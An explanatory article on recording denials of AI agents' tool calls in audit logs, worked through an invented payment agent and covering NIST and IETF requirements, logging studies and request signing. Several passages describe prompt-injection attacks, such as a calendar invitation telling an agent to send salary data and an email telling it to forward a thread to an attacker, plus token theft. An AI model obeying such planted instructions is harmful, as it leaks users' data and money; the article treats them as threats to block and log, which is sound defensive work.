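# What to record when an automated agent's action is denied

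## How an automated system denies an action and records the denial

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, lists the usual parts of such a system: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. An agent works without a person watching each step, so its operator puts security controls between the agent and whatever it can change. A denial is a control's decision to block a requested action, and the denial record is the audit log entry for that decision. This record is often the only evidence of the request, because a blocked payment, for example, doesn't appear on the bank statement or in the supplier's books as a completed payment would.

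This section uses one invented example throughout. Agent buyer-7, acting for an employee named Dana, asks to pay 4,800 euros to supplier S, and the company's payment control denies the request. The payment would break two rules in version 12 of the company's payment policy. Rule 2 requires an approved payee, and S is not on the approved list. Rule 5 caps an agent's payments at 10,000 euros a day, and buyer-7 has already spent 6,100 that day, so this payment would bring the total to 10,900.

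### From tool call to reply

The request begins as a tool call. A tool is a function that an outside system offers to a model, with a name and a description of the arguments it accepts. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting models to other software. Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model itself chooses a tool based on the context and the user's prompts. In the example, the call names a payment tool and gives two arguments, the recipient and the amount. The requester is the agent or program that asked for the action, which here is buyer-7, not Dana, although buyer-7 acts on Dana's authority.

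Before the call can reach the payment system, it arrives at an enforcement point, which lets the action through or stops it. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this component is a gateway or proxy in front of the tool server, and every proposed action passes through it. Older designs put the enforcement point between a user and a resource. Here the check applies to each action, so buyer-7 may be allowed to use the payment system but not to send this payment.

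The enforcement point sends the request to a decision point, which evaluates it against the policy and returns allow or deny. A policy is a versioned set of rules, and each rule is one condition, such as "the payee must be approved". The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the same division and adds a policy information point, which supplies facts that the decision point needs but does not hold. For buyer-7, those facts are the list of approved payees and the total already spent today.

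*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a final specification from the OpenID Foundation, defines a common format for this exchange. The enforcement point sends a subject (buyer-7), an action (pay, with the amount as a property), a resource (the account of S) and, optionally, a context such as the time of day. The reply has one required field, which is either true or false. For buyer-7's request it is false, so the enforcement point stops the call and the agent receives a message saying so.

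Whether a denial gets recorded depends on when the system writes its log. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) gives a short algorithm that evaluates the policy, logs the decision, and only then runs the tool or returns an error. A system that logs only after a tool has run will have no record of denied calls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise has the system record every decision, whether or not the action proceeds.

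The decision point holds the policy version, the rules and the values it read. The enforcement point holds the call as it arrived, and is the only place to see whether the call stopped. Gazitt and colleagues state that the decision point must trust the enforcement point to send correct values, so a record from the decision point alone contains the request as the enforcement point described it. Their API lets the enforcement point attach an identifier to each request and requires the decision point to return it, which is enough to join the two records later.

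### Denials and other reasons why an action does not happen

A payment can fail to go out for many reasons, and only some of them are denials. The table varies the example.

| What happens | What it is | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The decision point returns deny under rules 2 and 5 | Denial | Denial record |
| The model finds the invoice suspicious and never calls the tool | The model declines | The agent's own log, if anywhere; no control saw a request |
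| The call lacks an amount, or the payment server crashes | Error | Operational log |
| The payment server does not answer in time | Timeout | Operational log, with the outcome marked unknown |
| The policy asks for human approval and the reviewer says no | Human reviewer's no | Audit log, under its own code and with the reviewer's name |
| Buyer-7 presents an expired credential | Failed authentication | Denial record, with the identity marked unverified |
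| Buyer-7 sends too many calls in a minute | Rate limit | Denial record, under its own code |

Software does not always distinguish denials from errors, though the Authorization API mostly does. It returns a denial as a successful reply, with status code 200 and the decision set to false, and uses codes in the 400s and 500s for faults in the request or its processing. Code 401 means that the enforcement point failed to authenticate itself to the decision point, and does not concern buyer-7's credentials. The distinction is less clear when the enforcement point sends several questions in one message, because an evaluation that fails also comes back as false, with the error in an optional field. A log that keeps only the true or false value would record "resource not found" as a denial.

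The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two ways to report errors. Protocol errors cover unknown tools, malformed requests and server faults, while tool execution errors cover failures of the outside service, invalid input and breaches of business logic. A denial by a security control is in neither list, so the developer has to choose which type to use. A developer guide from the MCP project advises choosing according to who should receive the error, since the model sees tool execution errors and the host program (the application in which the model runs) handles protocol errors. Either way, the agent's side receives the denial as a failure, so counting denials from the replies alone would be unreliable.

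Denials by a human reviewer are awkward to record because the reviewer evaluates no policy and may give no reason. Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* sensibly returns one error when policy denies a call and another when a reviewer does. But its algorithm, as printed, logs only the decision to ask for approval. If the reviewer says no, the algorithm returns the error without logging again, so the reviewer's answer is lost unless the approval function records it separately.

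Failed authentication and rate limits both meet the definition of a denial, because in each case a control decides not to let the action happen. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, uses one event format for permission denials and rate limits and gives each its own code. The records will differ in what they can hold. After a failed authentication, the system has only a claimed name, and it has no rule to cite if the decision point never ran. A rate limit typically depends on the number of calls and a maximum, regardless of the payee. Rule 5 resembles a rate limit but concerns money, and the decision point evaluates it with the rest of the policy.

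The record should distinguish between a decision point that does not respond and a payment server that does not respond. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) prescribes an enforcement point that fails closed, which means it stops the action whenever it cannot obtain a decision. The control has then denied the payment, and the record should give the missing decision as the cause. If the payment server does not respond, the control has already allowed the call, and nobody yet knows whether the money moved.

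### The audit record, the debugging log and the reply

One denial can produce three pieces of text: an audit record, a debugging log, and a reply to the requester. The audit record gives evidence to investigators, auditors, and policy maintainers who were not there when the denial happened. The debugging log helps engineers keep the software running, and they may trim or delete it after a few days.

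For buyer-7, the audit record would contain version 12, rules 2 and 5, and the 6,100 euros already spent. The debugging log might contain only a request to the decision point that completed normally with code 200, so an engineer searching it for errors would miss the denial. The reply could be one sentence, such as "S is not an approved payee." *Before the Tool Call* describes a similar case, in which a banking agent receives a reason code and can tell its user that the recipient is not on the approved list without exposing internal policy details. Gazitt and colleagues include a sample reply with one reason for administrators, which identifies the failed policy, and a vaguer one for users.

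Many systems keep little more than a debugging log. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, says that the protocol leaves audit requirements to implementers and that many of them omit logging or keep only minimal operational metadata, though it gives no count. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that clients log tool usage for audit.

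*Brain API* (2026), a paper on a control layer for agents, tries to measure what is lost when a record contains too little. It lists six questions an auditor might ask after the fact and checks which can be answered from the record alone. Two could be answered from a log of one proposal and one verdict. All six could be answered from the paper's own fuller record, which was also enough to re-derive the option the system had selected in 10 out of 10 decisions. The sample is tiny, and the result follows almost by definition, as the paper partly acknowledges, since two of the four unanswered questions concern alternatives that a simple allow-or-deny control never receives. The re-derivation takes the recorded policy results as given and picks the top-ranked option that passed, so it tests the selection but not the policy verdicts. Still, whether anyone can reproduce the decision from the record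 is a question that applies to any denial, and it was one of the four that the shorter log left unanswered.

### Four uses of a denial record

Buyer-7's denial might be a mistake; perhaps S is a genuine supplier that nobody had approved yet. Someone then has to find out that the payee list was a cause of the denial, and that the agent and the bank were not, and then correct the list. Repairing a wrong denial this way is close to what *OpenPort Protocol* calls reproducible debugging of agent behaviour.

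Correct denials can also help detect attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. An attacker who does not know the policy is more likely to attempt something it forbids, so a string of denied payments to unapproved payees could reveal an attack that the permitted payments would not. This works only if the organisation has restricted the agent's permissions enough for a control to block some of the attacker's actions, which it had not done in the agencies' scenario. NSA asks for logs that help detect repeated requests and authorization failures, and *Before the Tool Call* proposes computing denial rates from its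 log. A rising denial rate is not enough to identify an attack, since a faulty update to the payee list would also raise it.

After an incident, investigators have to put events in order. *OpenPort Protocol* lists "what was attempted" among the questions that operators cannot answer without an audit trail. Records of denied attempts can show when an intruder's attempts began and what the intruder tried before something worked.

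The last use of a denial record is to prove that a control worked. If no payment went to an unapproved payee for three months, rule 2 may have blocked attempts, or nobody may have tried. A denial record that cites rule 2 is direct evidence that the check ran and stopped a payment on that occasion. It does not show whether other payments bypassed the enforcement point.

### Hashes and digital signatures

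All four uses depend on a record that people can trust, and two cryptographic tools help make it trustworthy. A hash function turns data of any length into a fixed-length string, called a hash or message digest. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* describes the hash functions it approves as one-way and collision-resistant. One-way means that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces an output chosen in advance, and collision-resistant means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. If someone edits buyer-7's record from 4,800 euros to 480, the digest of the edited text will not match the digest from the day of writing. This check is useful only if the old digest is stored where the editor cannot change it, because anyone can compute a new one.

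A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer computes the signature from the data with a secret private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. A signature on buyer-7's request ties the request to a key, and a signature on the denial record ties the record to the control that wrote it. Neither signature makes the content true, since a decision point can sign a record that contains the wrong daily total. A signature also identifies a key, not whoever is holding it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

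### Black's four-part list

John R. Black III proposes four elements that every record of a denial must capture. He lists them in *The Silent Security Crisis*, a post on the developer site DEV Community that was online by February 2026, and takes them from a book he was then preparing on security between AI agents. Applying them to buyer-7 gives a first outline of the record.

| Part | What Black asks for | Buyer-7's denial |
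|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic proof of who made the request, since a self-reported name is worthless | Buyer-7, acting for Dana |
| Action context | The exact operation and resource | Pay 4,800 euros to S |
| System state | Everything that influenced the decision, such as active policies and time limits | Policy version 12; S not on the approved list; 6,100 euros already spent |
| Reasoning | The specific rule, threshold or policy that triggered the denial | Rule 2, approved payee; rule 5, cap of 10,000 euros a day |

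"Reasoning" here means the basis for the control's decision, not the chain of thought that a language model may produce before it calls a tool.

The list is a practitioner's proposal, and Black offers no data for it. He claims that most multi-agent systems log successes thoroughly but barely log denials, though he names no systems and cites no survey. NSA's remark about missing logs is consistent with his claim but also lacks figures. Some of his practical advice seems sound. He counts failed authentication and rate limits as denials, along with denials by policy, and he wants security logs to have separate storage, retention periods and access controls from operational logs. He also wants denials to affect agents' trust scores, which is a more contentious idea.

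Black wants every denial to follow a single schema, whichever control it came from, which would spare investigators from matching up incompatible formats. He adds that entries that don't conform should be kept out of the log. But an attacker's malformed request may well produce a malformed entry, and under this rule it would leave no trace. Logging the entry anyway, marked as having failed the schema check, would keep the evidence.

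## What standards ask for and what software records

Besides Black, standards bodies and legislators have set out requirements for audit records. Most cover who made a request and what it was for. Few require the reason for a denial, and the software researchers have examined often leaves out much more than the reason.

### NIST's controls for audit records

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, and many non-federal organisations also use it. Its control AU-3 covers the content of audit records. Tarleton State University's copy of the control, *AU-3*, requires a record to establish six things: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects associated with it.

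For buyer-7, one log line could meet all six by giving the time, the payment gateway, the machine that sent the call, the words "payment request" and "denied", and the names buyer-7 and S. It could omit the amount of 4,800 euros, the policy version and the rules. An employee reading it would know that the payment had failed, but not whether to get S approved, wait for the daily cap to reset, or accept the denial.

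STIG Viewer's *Content of Audit Records*, which reproduces the current Revision 5, explains "outcome" as success or failure plus event-specific results, such as the system's security posture after the event. But Buyer-7's denial depended on the state before the event, when the day's total was 6,100 euros.

AU-3 has an enhancement, AU-3(1), in NIST's moderate and high baselines, the control sets for systems where a breach would do more damage. According to CSF Tools' *AU-3(1): Additional Audit Information*, records must contain "organization-defined additional information", which each organisation specifies for itself. The access control rules invoked appear only in the guidance below that requirement, as something organisations may consider adding. An organisation could specify other information and comply with AU-3(1) without ever recording rule 2 or rule 5.

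In an older wording on STIG Viewer, apparently from Revision 4, the guidance to AU-3, which also applies to low-impact systems, listed the rules invoked as an example of what to record. CSF Tools' *03.03.02* shows that a related NIST publication, SP 800-171 Revision 3, still lists them in the guidance to the requirement itself. None of the three texts requires recording the rules, but an operator of a low-impact system who reads only the current AU-3 will no longer find them among the examples.

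AU-3 applies to denials only if an organisation has chosen to log them. FedRAMP, the US government programme that assesses cloud services, includes a companion control, AU-2, in its *Audit and Accountability*. Under AU-2, each organisation specifies which types of event it logs and explains why they are adequate for investigating incidents. An organisation could leave denied tool calls off its list, but it would then have to argue that its investigators can do their work without them.

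*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. In that paper, NIST observes that companies' audit infrastructure was not built for delegation among several agents, and calls for logs that the agents cannot tamper with. A log could trace delegation and resist tampering but still omit the rule behind a denial.

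### The IETF draft on agent authentication

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the Internet's technical standards, has a draft written specifically for agents. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, explain how to apply existing identity and authorization standards to agents, without defining new protocols. Their draft requires durable, tamper-evident logs of authorization decisions, which would include denials, and sets seven minimum fields for each audit event:

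- the authenticated identifier of the agent
- the user or system on whose behalf the agent acts, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the authorization decision
- a timestamp and a correlation identifier, which is a value that links the records of one request or task across components
- the posture assessment or risk state that influenced the decision
- any remediation or revocation, and its cause

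This list suits buyer-7 better than AU-3's. Dana's name would have its own field, and the agent's name would have to be authenticated. An investigator could also use the correlation identifier to find the matching entries at the gateway and the decision point.

The sixth field covers only part of what Black calls system state. The draft defines posture assessment as the evaluation of signals about an agent, including its software, deployment context and runtime environment. This would include whether buyer-7 was running an approved version of its software. But the 6,100 euros already spent and S's absence from the payee list are facts about the company's business, so a developer could reasonably read the field as excluding both.

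No field records a determining rule, meaning a rule whose result led to the denial. The draft requires a cause for each revocation but not for a denial. It requires any policy format to support versioning, but the record need not name the version that the decision point used. An auditor could try to work out the version from the timestamp and the history of policy updates, but would get it wrong if the decision came from a server still running version 11 after the others had moved to version 12. Judging compliance as the draft recommends, by comparing recorded decisions with the policy, requires this information.

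The July 2026 version of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues has the same seven fields as the June version. The survey by Surapani and colleagues describes the draft as an individual submission that no working group had adopted, which was its status on 16 August. The IETF's status page, last updated on 9 September, shows that the working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) has since adopted it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The adopted text is a starting point, and the group can still change the fields.

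Two other drafts, both submitted to the IETF, address what this one leaves open. According to the draft on authorization evidence, the seven fields come without a format for the evidence record, so two companies could both comply and still be unable to read each other's logs. According to the draft on audit architecture, existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events and do not consistently record who delegated what to whom.

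### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Surapani and colleagues summarise Article 12 of the EU AI Act as requiring high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can trace how the systems operated. They note that writers on agent security often mistakenly cite Article 13 for this duty, which instead covers transparency towards the organisations that deploy a system. The Act requires outcomes such as traceability and human oversight, and leaves the design of the record to the provider.

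Many agents will fall outside Article 12. Agents used in areas such as healthcare, employment, education, critical infrastructure or law enforcement may count as high-risk, depending on their purpose. The Act exempts systems in these areas that only perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks and do not materially influence a decision, unless they profile people. Buyer-7, which pays a company's suppliers, is probably not high-risk.

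The duties also do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

### The lists compared with Black's four elements

Surapani and colleagues also offer their own list of what to record. It is a synthesis by researchers, and nobody is required to follow it. The list includes the instruction behind a request, the delegation chain at the time of the call (the sequence of people and programs on whose authority the agent acts), and the tool's inputs with sensitive fields redacted. For each policy decision, it includes the outcome, the risk score, the approval status and the matched rule.

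| List | Identity | Action context | System state | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU-3 | Individuals, subjects and objects involved | Type, place and source of the event; no arguments | Time of the event | Outcome only |
| AU-3(1) | Members of group accounts, as an optional example | Whatever the organisation adds | Whatever the organisation adds | Rules invoked, as an optional example |
| IETF draft, Kasselman and colleagues | Authenticated agent, and the user or system it acts for | Tool and action; arguments not mentioned | Posture or risk state; no policy version | Decision only |
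| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Left to the provider | Left to the provider | Left to the provider | Left to the provider |
| Survey, Surapani and colleagues | Full delegation chain | Inputs, partly redacted, and the instruction behind them | Scope, time limits and risk score | Outcome and matched rule |

For the action column, a record of the verb "pay" and its target can satisfy both AU-3 and the IETF draft. Neither expressly requires the effect-setting arguments, the parts of a request that determine what it would do, such as the recipient and the amount. For a payment, an investigator would mainly want to know these arguments. Without them, denied requests for 48 euros and 48,000 euros could produce identical records.

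Surapani and colleagues illustrate their list with an invented attack. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The agent tries to read the salary from the personnel system and then to send an email. The control denies both calls because the user had delegated only the reading of a calendar and the arguments came from an untrusted source. It does not need to recognise the instruction as malicious.

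The resulting record holds the redacted arguments, the matched rule, the outcome, and the untrusted sources that influenced the call. AU-3 and the IETF draft do not list those sources. For buyer-7, the sources might show that the request to pay S came from an emailed invoice, which would give an investigator a place to start. They would be hard to collect, because tracking untrusted content once an agent has summarised it or stored it in memory is an open problem, according to the survey.

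### What server software logs

Ordinary servers have had access controls for decades, so they offer evidence of what programs log when they deny access. In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (2023), Shen, Shan and Zhou examined five widely used open-source programs: the Apache httpd web server, the PostgreSQL database, the file-transfer servers Vsftpd and Proftpd, and the network file server NFS-Ganesha. They used error codes and access-check functions in the source code to find places where each program denies access. At each place, they noted whether the program logs a message by default, and whether the message identifies the subject (who was denied), the action and the object.

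| Program | Denial points with no message by default | Messages lacking the subject | Messages lacking the action | Messages lacking the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache httpd | 35.4% | 88.7% | 21.7% | 15.7% |
| PostgreSQL | 22.2% | 73.5% | 64.7% | 28.6% |
| Vsftpd | 14.1% | 96.7% | 32.7% | 75.4% |
| NFS-Ganesha | 64.7% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Proftpd | 43.2% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first column counts places in the code, not actual denials. A server may deny thousands of requests a day at one well-logged point and almost never reach a point that logs nothing, so the share of actual denials that go unrecorded could be much lower or higher. All five programs are open-source and written in C or C++, and Shen and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to other software.

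At most of the points where NFS-Ganesha silently denies a request, it does write a message at the debug level, which administrators usually leave off. To see it, they would have to restart the server with debugging on and reproduce the denied request. That is inconvenient on a file server and may be impossible with an agent, because a language model given the same task again may choose a different call.

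The subject is the detail most often missing, omitted from about 82% of the messages in the study. It is also hard to identify because programs act for one another. A database can typically identify only the account of the application server that sent the query, not the person who clicked a button. The same problem applies to Buyer-7 and Dana, so a record naming only one of them would be incomplete.

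Shen and colleagues did not count how many messages gave the reason for the denial, but they describe cases where the reason was missing. Apache can deny a request because of the client's address, the request method or an environment variable, and all three produce the same generic error code. In a Vsftpd case, a pattern in the deny_file setting stopped a user from downloading a file, but the log showed only "Permission denied". Not knowing the cause, the administrator tried several other changes, some of which opened the server to more users.

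Better messages would not have taken much work, because the relevant information was available in the same function as the access check at 70.8% to 100% of the logged points, depending on the program. Developers seem to have added much of this information later, as problems came up. The public histories of four of the programs contain 245 patches that added denial messages and 3,792 that revised them.

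### Two trials with system administrators

Shen and colleagues then built SecLog, a tool that searches source code for places where a program denies access without logging it, and for log messages that lack useful details. Across ten server programs, it added 380 log statements and improved 550 existing ones. The team reported 114 of these changes to the programs' developers, who had accepted 70 by publication.

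To test SecLog's messages, the team had 32 system administrators work on six real access problems. The administrators made 27 fixes that gave someone more access than necessary when they had the original messages, compared with one when they had SecLog's. Diagnosis time fell by 64.2% on average.

A second trial tested *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023), a more ambitious tool that tries out changes to a server's configuration. It then reports which settings are related to the denial, which changes would allow the request, and how each change would affect access to the rest of the system. Across 20 participants and five real problems, the share of insecure fixes fell from 44.0% to 2.0%, and diagnosis time fell by 62.0% on average. In a separate test without human participants, Multiview diagnosed 89 of 112 real failure cases.

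These effects are large, but the samples are small and the same three researchers built and tested both tools. The SecLog trial is the better evidence for denial records because it compared one set of log messages with another. But SecLog adds several kinds of detail, so the trial cannot show whether the subject, the object or the relevant setting made the difference. Multiview does much more than a record does, since it suggests repairs and works out their side effects, so its result supports giving administrators better diagnostic tools and only indirectly supports longer log entries.

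Buyer-7's company could make the same mistake as the administrators. An employee who sees only "payment denied" might switch off the payee check for every agent, letting them all pay anyone. If the message mentioned the payee list, the employee could see that getting S approved would be a smaller fix. The message would also have to mention the daily cap, or the payment would fail again for a reason the employee had not seen.

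But both trials began with legitimate users who needed access, so participants only had to find a safe way to grant it. Someone reviewing buyer-7's denial must first decide whether it was a mistake. An attacker might have sent the invoice from S hoping that a helpful employee would add S to the list, and a record that names the missing approval could make such an attack easier. The trials did not test that judgement or measure whether better records help anyone detect attacks, and they involved no AI agents.

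### What agent systems record

The evidence on agent systems is thinner. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They infer that, if the sample is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments. This overstates the result, because the survey counted organisations rather than deployments, and an organisation that can trace its agents' actions in nine environments out of ten would fall among the other 72%.

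The survey also rates three ways of building an agent system against its own requirements. The first uses the Model Context Protocol with OAuth, a common standard for delegated access. The agent's software and the tool server authenticate each other, but the access token does not carry the human sponsor. The second is Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial platform, where each call is attributable to a service role but not to the human sponsor. If buyer-7 ran on either, Dana's name would have to come from another source. The third is an invented workflow across two organisations that share no log store, and the survey finds no way to correlate their records. The ratings are based on specifications and platform documentation, not on logs from live systems.

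*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) gives a more detailed example, a research prototype of a checking layer for agents that work across organisations. The layer verifies the requester's key and certificate, checks that the agent runs its approved model, tools and system prompt, and then applies policy rules to each tool call. A separate component keeps a signed log in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so later edits are detectable.

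Nguyen and Husain tested the system in a simulation of eight organisations, with attacks that included stolen certificates, replayed transactions and attempts to make one organisation alter its records for another. In the 11 attack scenarios run in every configuration, the share of attacks stopped rose from 40% with no checks to 80% with all checks enabled. Language models judged the outcomes and sometimes counted an attack as stopped because the agent's model refused to carry it out. But most of the improvement came from the checks, so the system makes many denials that investigators would want to see.

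The paper contradicts itself about whether the system records denied actions. Its diagrams and its comparison with earlier work describe a log of allowed actions. In the main description, however, the log records every checked action, and in the implementation section, the system adds an entry at each checked tool call, which would include calls that the policy then denied. Even on this second reading, a request with an expired certificate seems to leave no entry, because the system denies it before the agent can call any tool.

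Each log entry holds the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments, but it has no field for the decision or the rule behind it. Even if denied calls do produce entries, an investigator could not tell a blocked change from a successful one. In one run that Nguyen and Husain print, the terminal shows that the policy check denied a write because the request had started at another organisation. The program, like the servers, had this information when it made the decision, but the log entry has no field for it.

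A log of allowed actions can reveal some misuse. For example, ATI flags any single request that reads private data from two or more offices. Its policy rules permit these requests because legitimate tasks sometimes do the same. But a log of allowed actions would not contain repeated attempts to change another organisation's records, because a working control denies every attempt.

A simple test could show whether a system records its denials. Surapani and colleagues consider authorization testing for agents underdeveloped because existing benchmarks mainly measure whether agents complete tasks and resist injected instructions. They sketch five tests, one of which covers logging. In that test, an email agent has to summarise ten unread messages, one of which contains an instruction to forward the thread to an attacker. To pass, the system must block the forwarding and record the attempt in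 the audit trail, whether or not the block succeeds. The test as described does not require the entry to name the rule that blocked the message, but a developer could easily add that condition.

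## Identity: proving who made the denied request

Every denial record needs the requester's name, and that name is only as reliable as the check used to verify it. If the payment gateway, the enforcement point in the example, copied "buyer-7" from the request without checking it, any program that can reach the gateway could fill the log with denials under that name.

### Claimed, authenticated and attributed identity

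A claimed identity is the name given in a request. An authenticated identity is a name the system has checked against evidence, such as a signature made with buyer-7's key. Attributing a request means identifying the person or organisation answerable for it. Even if the gateway has authenticated buyer-7, the request to pay S might be attributable to Dana, who asked for the purchase, to the developers who configured the agent, or to an outsider whose invoice contained instructions that the model followed.

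Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe a case that authentication alone would not settle. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Even if all three agents had proved their identities at every step, the user would still not know which company owed a refund. To find out, someone has to compare what the user asked for with what each agent passed on.

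The gateway can record the claimed and authenticated names when it denies a request. The denial record should hold the evidence investigators need to determine who made the request. Their conclusion belongs in their own report because they reach it later and may revise it.

### Bearer tokens

Programs often authenticate with a bearer token, a string sent with each request. Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026) point out in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* that anyone who obtains such a token can use it. A server that accepts buyer-7's token can therefore confirm only that the sender had the token. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log file or crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction with a larger amount. The log entry for that transaction would name the token's rightful owner.

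Static API keys are also bearer credentials, and they are typically long-lived and hard to replace. Kasselman and colleagues call them an antipattern for agent identity, partly because they convey no identity. The name in the log comes from the operator's list of who received which key. A company that still uses API keys can record that name, but it should also record the authentication method so that nobody later mistakes the name for proof of who made the request.

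### An identifier and a key for each agent

Better evidence requires a name that belongs to one agent and a key that only that agent holds. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, a running program with its own identity, and require each agent to have exactly one workload identifier. One widely deployed kind is the SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) identifier, which consists of a trust domain, often corresponding to an organisation, and a path within that domain. Buyer-7's identifier might have the trust domain company.example and the path agents/buyer-7.

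Since an identifier is only a name, the agent also needs a credential that ties the name to a key. Before issuing one, a SPIFFE system can check the platform the program runs on and other facts about its environment. In the WIMSE group's drafts, the credential is a Workload Identity Token, in which an issuer certifies the agent's identifier, its public key and an expiry time. The agent keeps the matching private key, and IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) requires it to prove possession of that key to use the credential. A thief who copies only the token therefore cannot sign new requests as buyer-7.

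A SPIFFE identifier in a log does not show how strong the evidence of the requester's identity was. Some SPIFFE credentials bind the identifier to a key, but the JWT-SVID is a short-lived bearer token. Two entries could both name buyer-7 when only one requester proved it held a key, which is another reason to record the type of credential.

### Signing buyer-7's request

HTTP Message Signatures is an IETF standard for signing selected parts of a web request. Salowey and Sheffer (2026), in *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures*, specify which parts a workload must sign. For buyer-7, the agent's software would do the following:

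1. It writes a request to the payment service, with a body that names S and 4,800 euros.
2. It hashes the body and puts the digest in a header.
3. It assembles the text to sign, which includes the request method, the path, the query, the identity token, the content type and the body's digest. It adds the creation time, an expiry time a few minutes later, the intended recipient, and a nonce, which is a random value for one-time use.
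4. It signs this text with buyer-7's private key and sends the request with the signature and the identity token.

The gateway first checks that a trusted issuer signed the identity token and that the token has not expired. It takes buyer-7's public key from the token and uses it to check the request's signature. It also hashes the body it received and compares the result with the signed digest. Finally, it checks that the signature is within its time limits and that the intended recipient matches a value in the gateway's configuration. The draft recommends but does not require that the gateway reject a nonce it has already seen.

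If a proxy had changed the amount from 480 euros to 4,800, the digests would differ and the check would fail. The signature does not cover the host name, because proxies and load balancers commonly rewrite it, so the signed recipient value serves its purpose instead.

The Workload Proof Token is a simpler alternative that also works outside HTTP, for example in message queues. The agent signs a small separate token. Campbell and Schwenkschuster require this token to include an expiry time, a unique identifier, a hash of the identity token and an audience, which is normally the address of the request. The token does not cover the request body. A valid proof token would show that someone with buyer-7's key called the payment service, but not that they asked to pay 4,800 euros to S. A malicious proxy could change the amount, and the denial record would then attach buyer-7's name to a payment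 the agent never requested.

HTTP Message Signatures are therefore the better evidence for payments. A company that prefers proof tokens could add a field with the hash of the body, since the draft allows extra fields in closed environments. Each recipient would have to support the field, because under the draft, recipients are to ignore fields they do not recognize.

Agents can also authenticate at the connection level through mutual TLS, in which both ends present certificates when they set up an encrypted channel. Kasselman and colleagues warn that proxies and load balancers often end one connection and open another, which breaks the link to the original sender. The gateway might then authenticate the load balancer and record it as the requester. Mutual TLS also doesn't sign individual requests, so the denial record's only evidence of who sent the request is the gateway's statement that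 the connection belonged to buyer-7.

### The delegation chain from Dana to buyer-7

Dana's name can come from an access token, since Buyer-7's signature does not identify her. An authorization server issues the token after she approves the agent's access. In the scheme that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the token identifies the agent in its `client_id` field and the user in its `sub` (subject) field.

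OAuth Token Exchange, a standard for swapping one token for another, adds an actor claim called `act`. Suppose buyer-7 had passed the payment on to a sub-agent called pay-2. The sub-agent's token could then contain this chain:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "pay-2",
    "act": { "sub": "buyer-7" }
  }
}
```

The request is made on Dana's behalf. Pay-2 is the current actor, and buyer-7, nested inside, acted earlier. If the authorization server signs the token, pay-2 cannot remove buyer-7 from the chain without invalidating the signature. Under the standard, an access rule may depend on Dana and pay-2, but earlier actors are included for information only. Buyer-7's part in the request could therefore matter a great deal to an investigator even if it had no effect on the decision.

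Kühlewind and Birkholz distinguish this cryptographic chain from a tracing chain, which is a plain list of names for use in audit records and message headers. Their sample record holds only the tracing chain and leaves the cryptographic one in the token. If the company discards the token, it can no longer verify the chain and has to trust whoever wrote the record. But keeping tokens in a log is risky, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging an identifier or a hash instead. A hash can confirm that a given token was the one in the request, but only if someone, such as the authorization server, has kept a copy of the token.

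The field names can also mislead. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the user as the `sub` of any token issued for a task, but their sample token has the agent in that field and the user only in the tracing chain. They call the samples placeholders, so this may be a slip. Still, a gateway that logged `sub` as the requester would record Dana if the token followed their description and buyer-7 if it followed their sample. The record should label each name with its role, such as "user" or "current actor".

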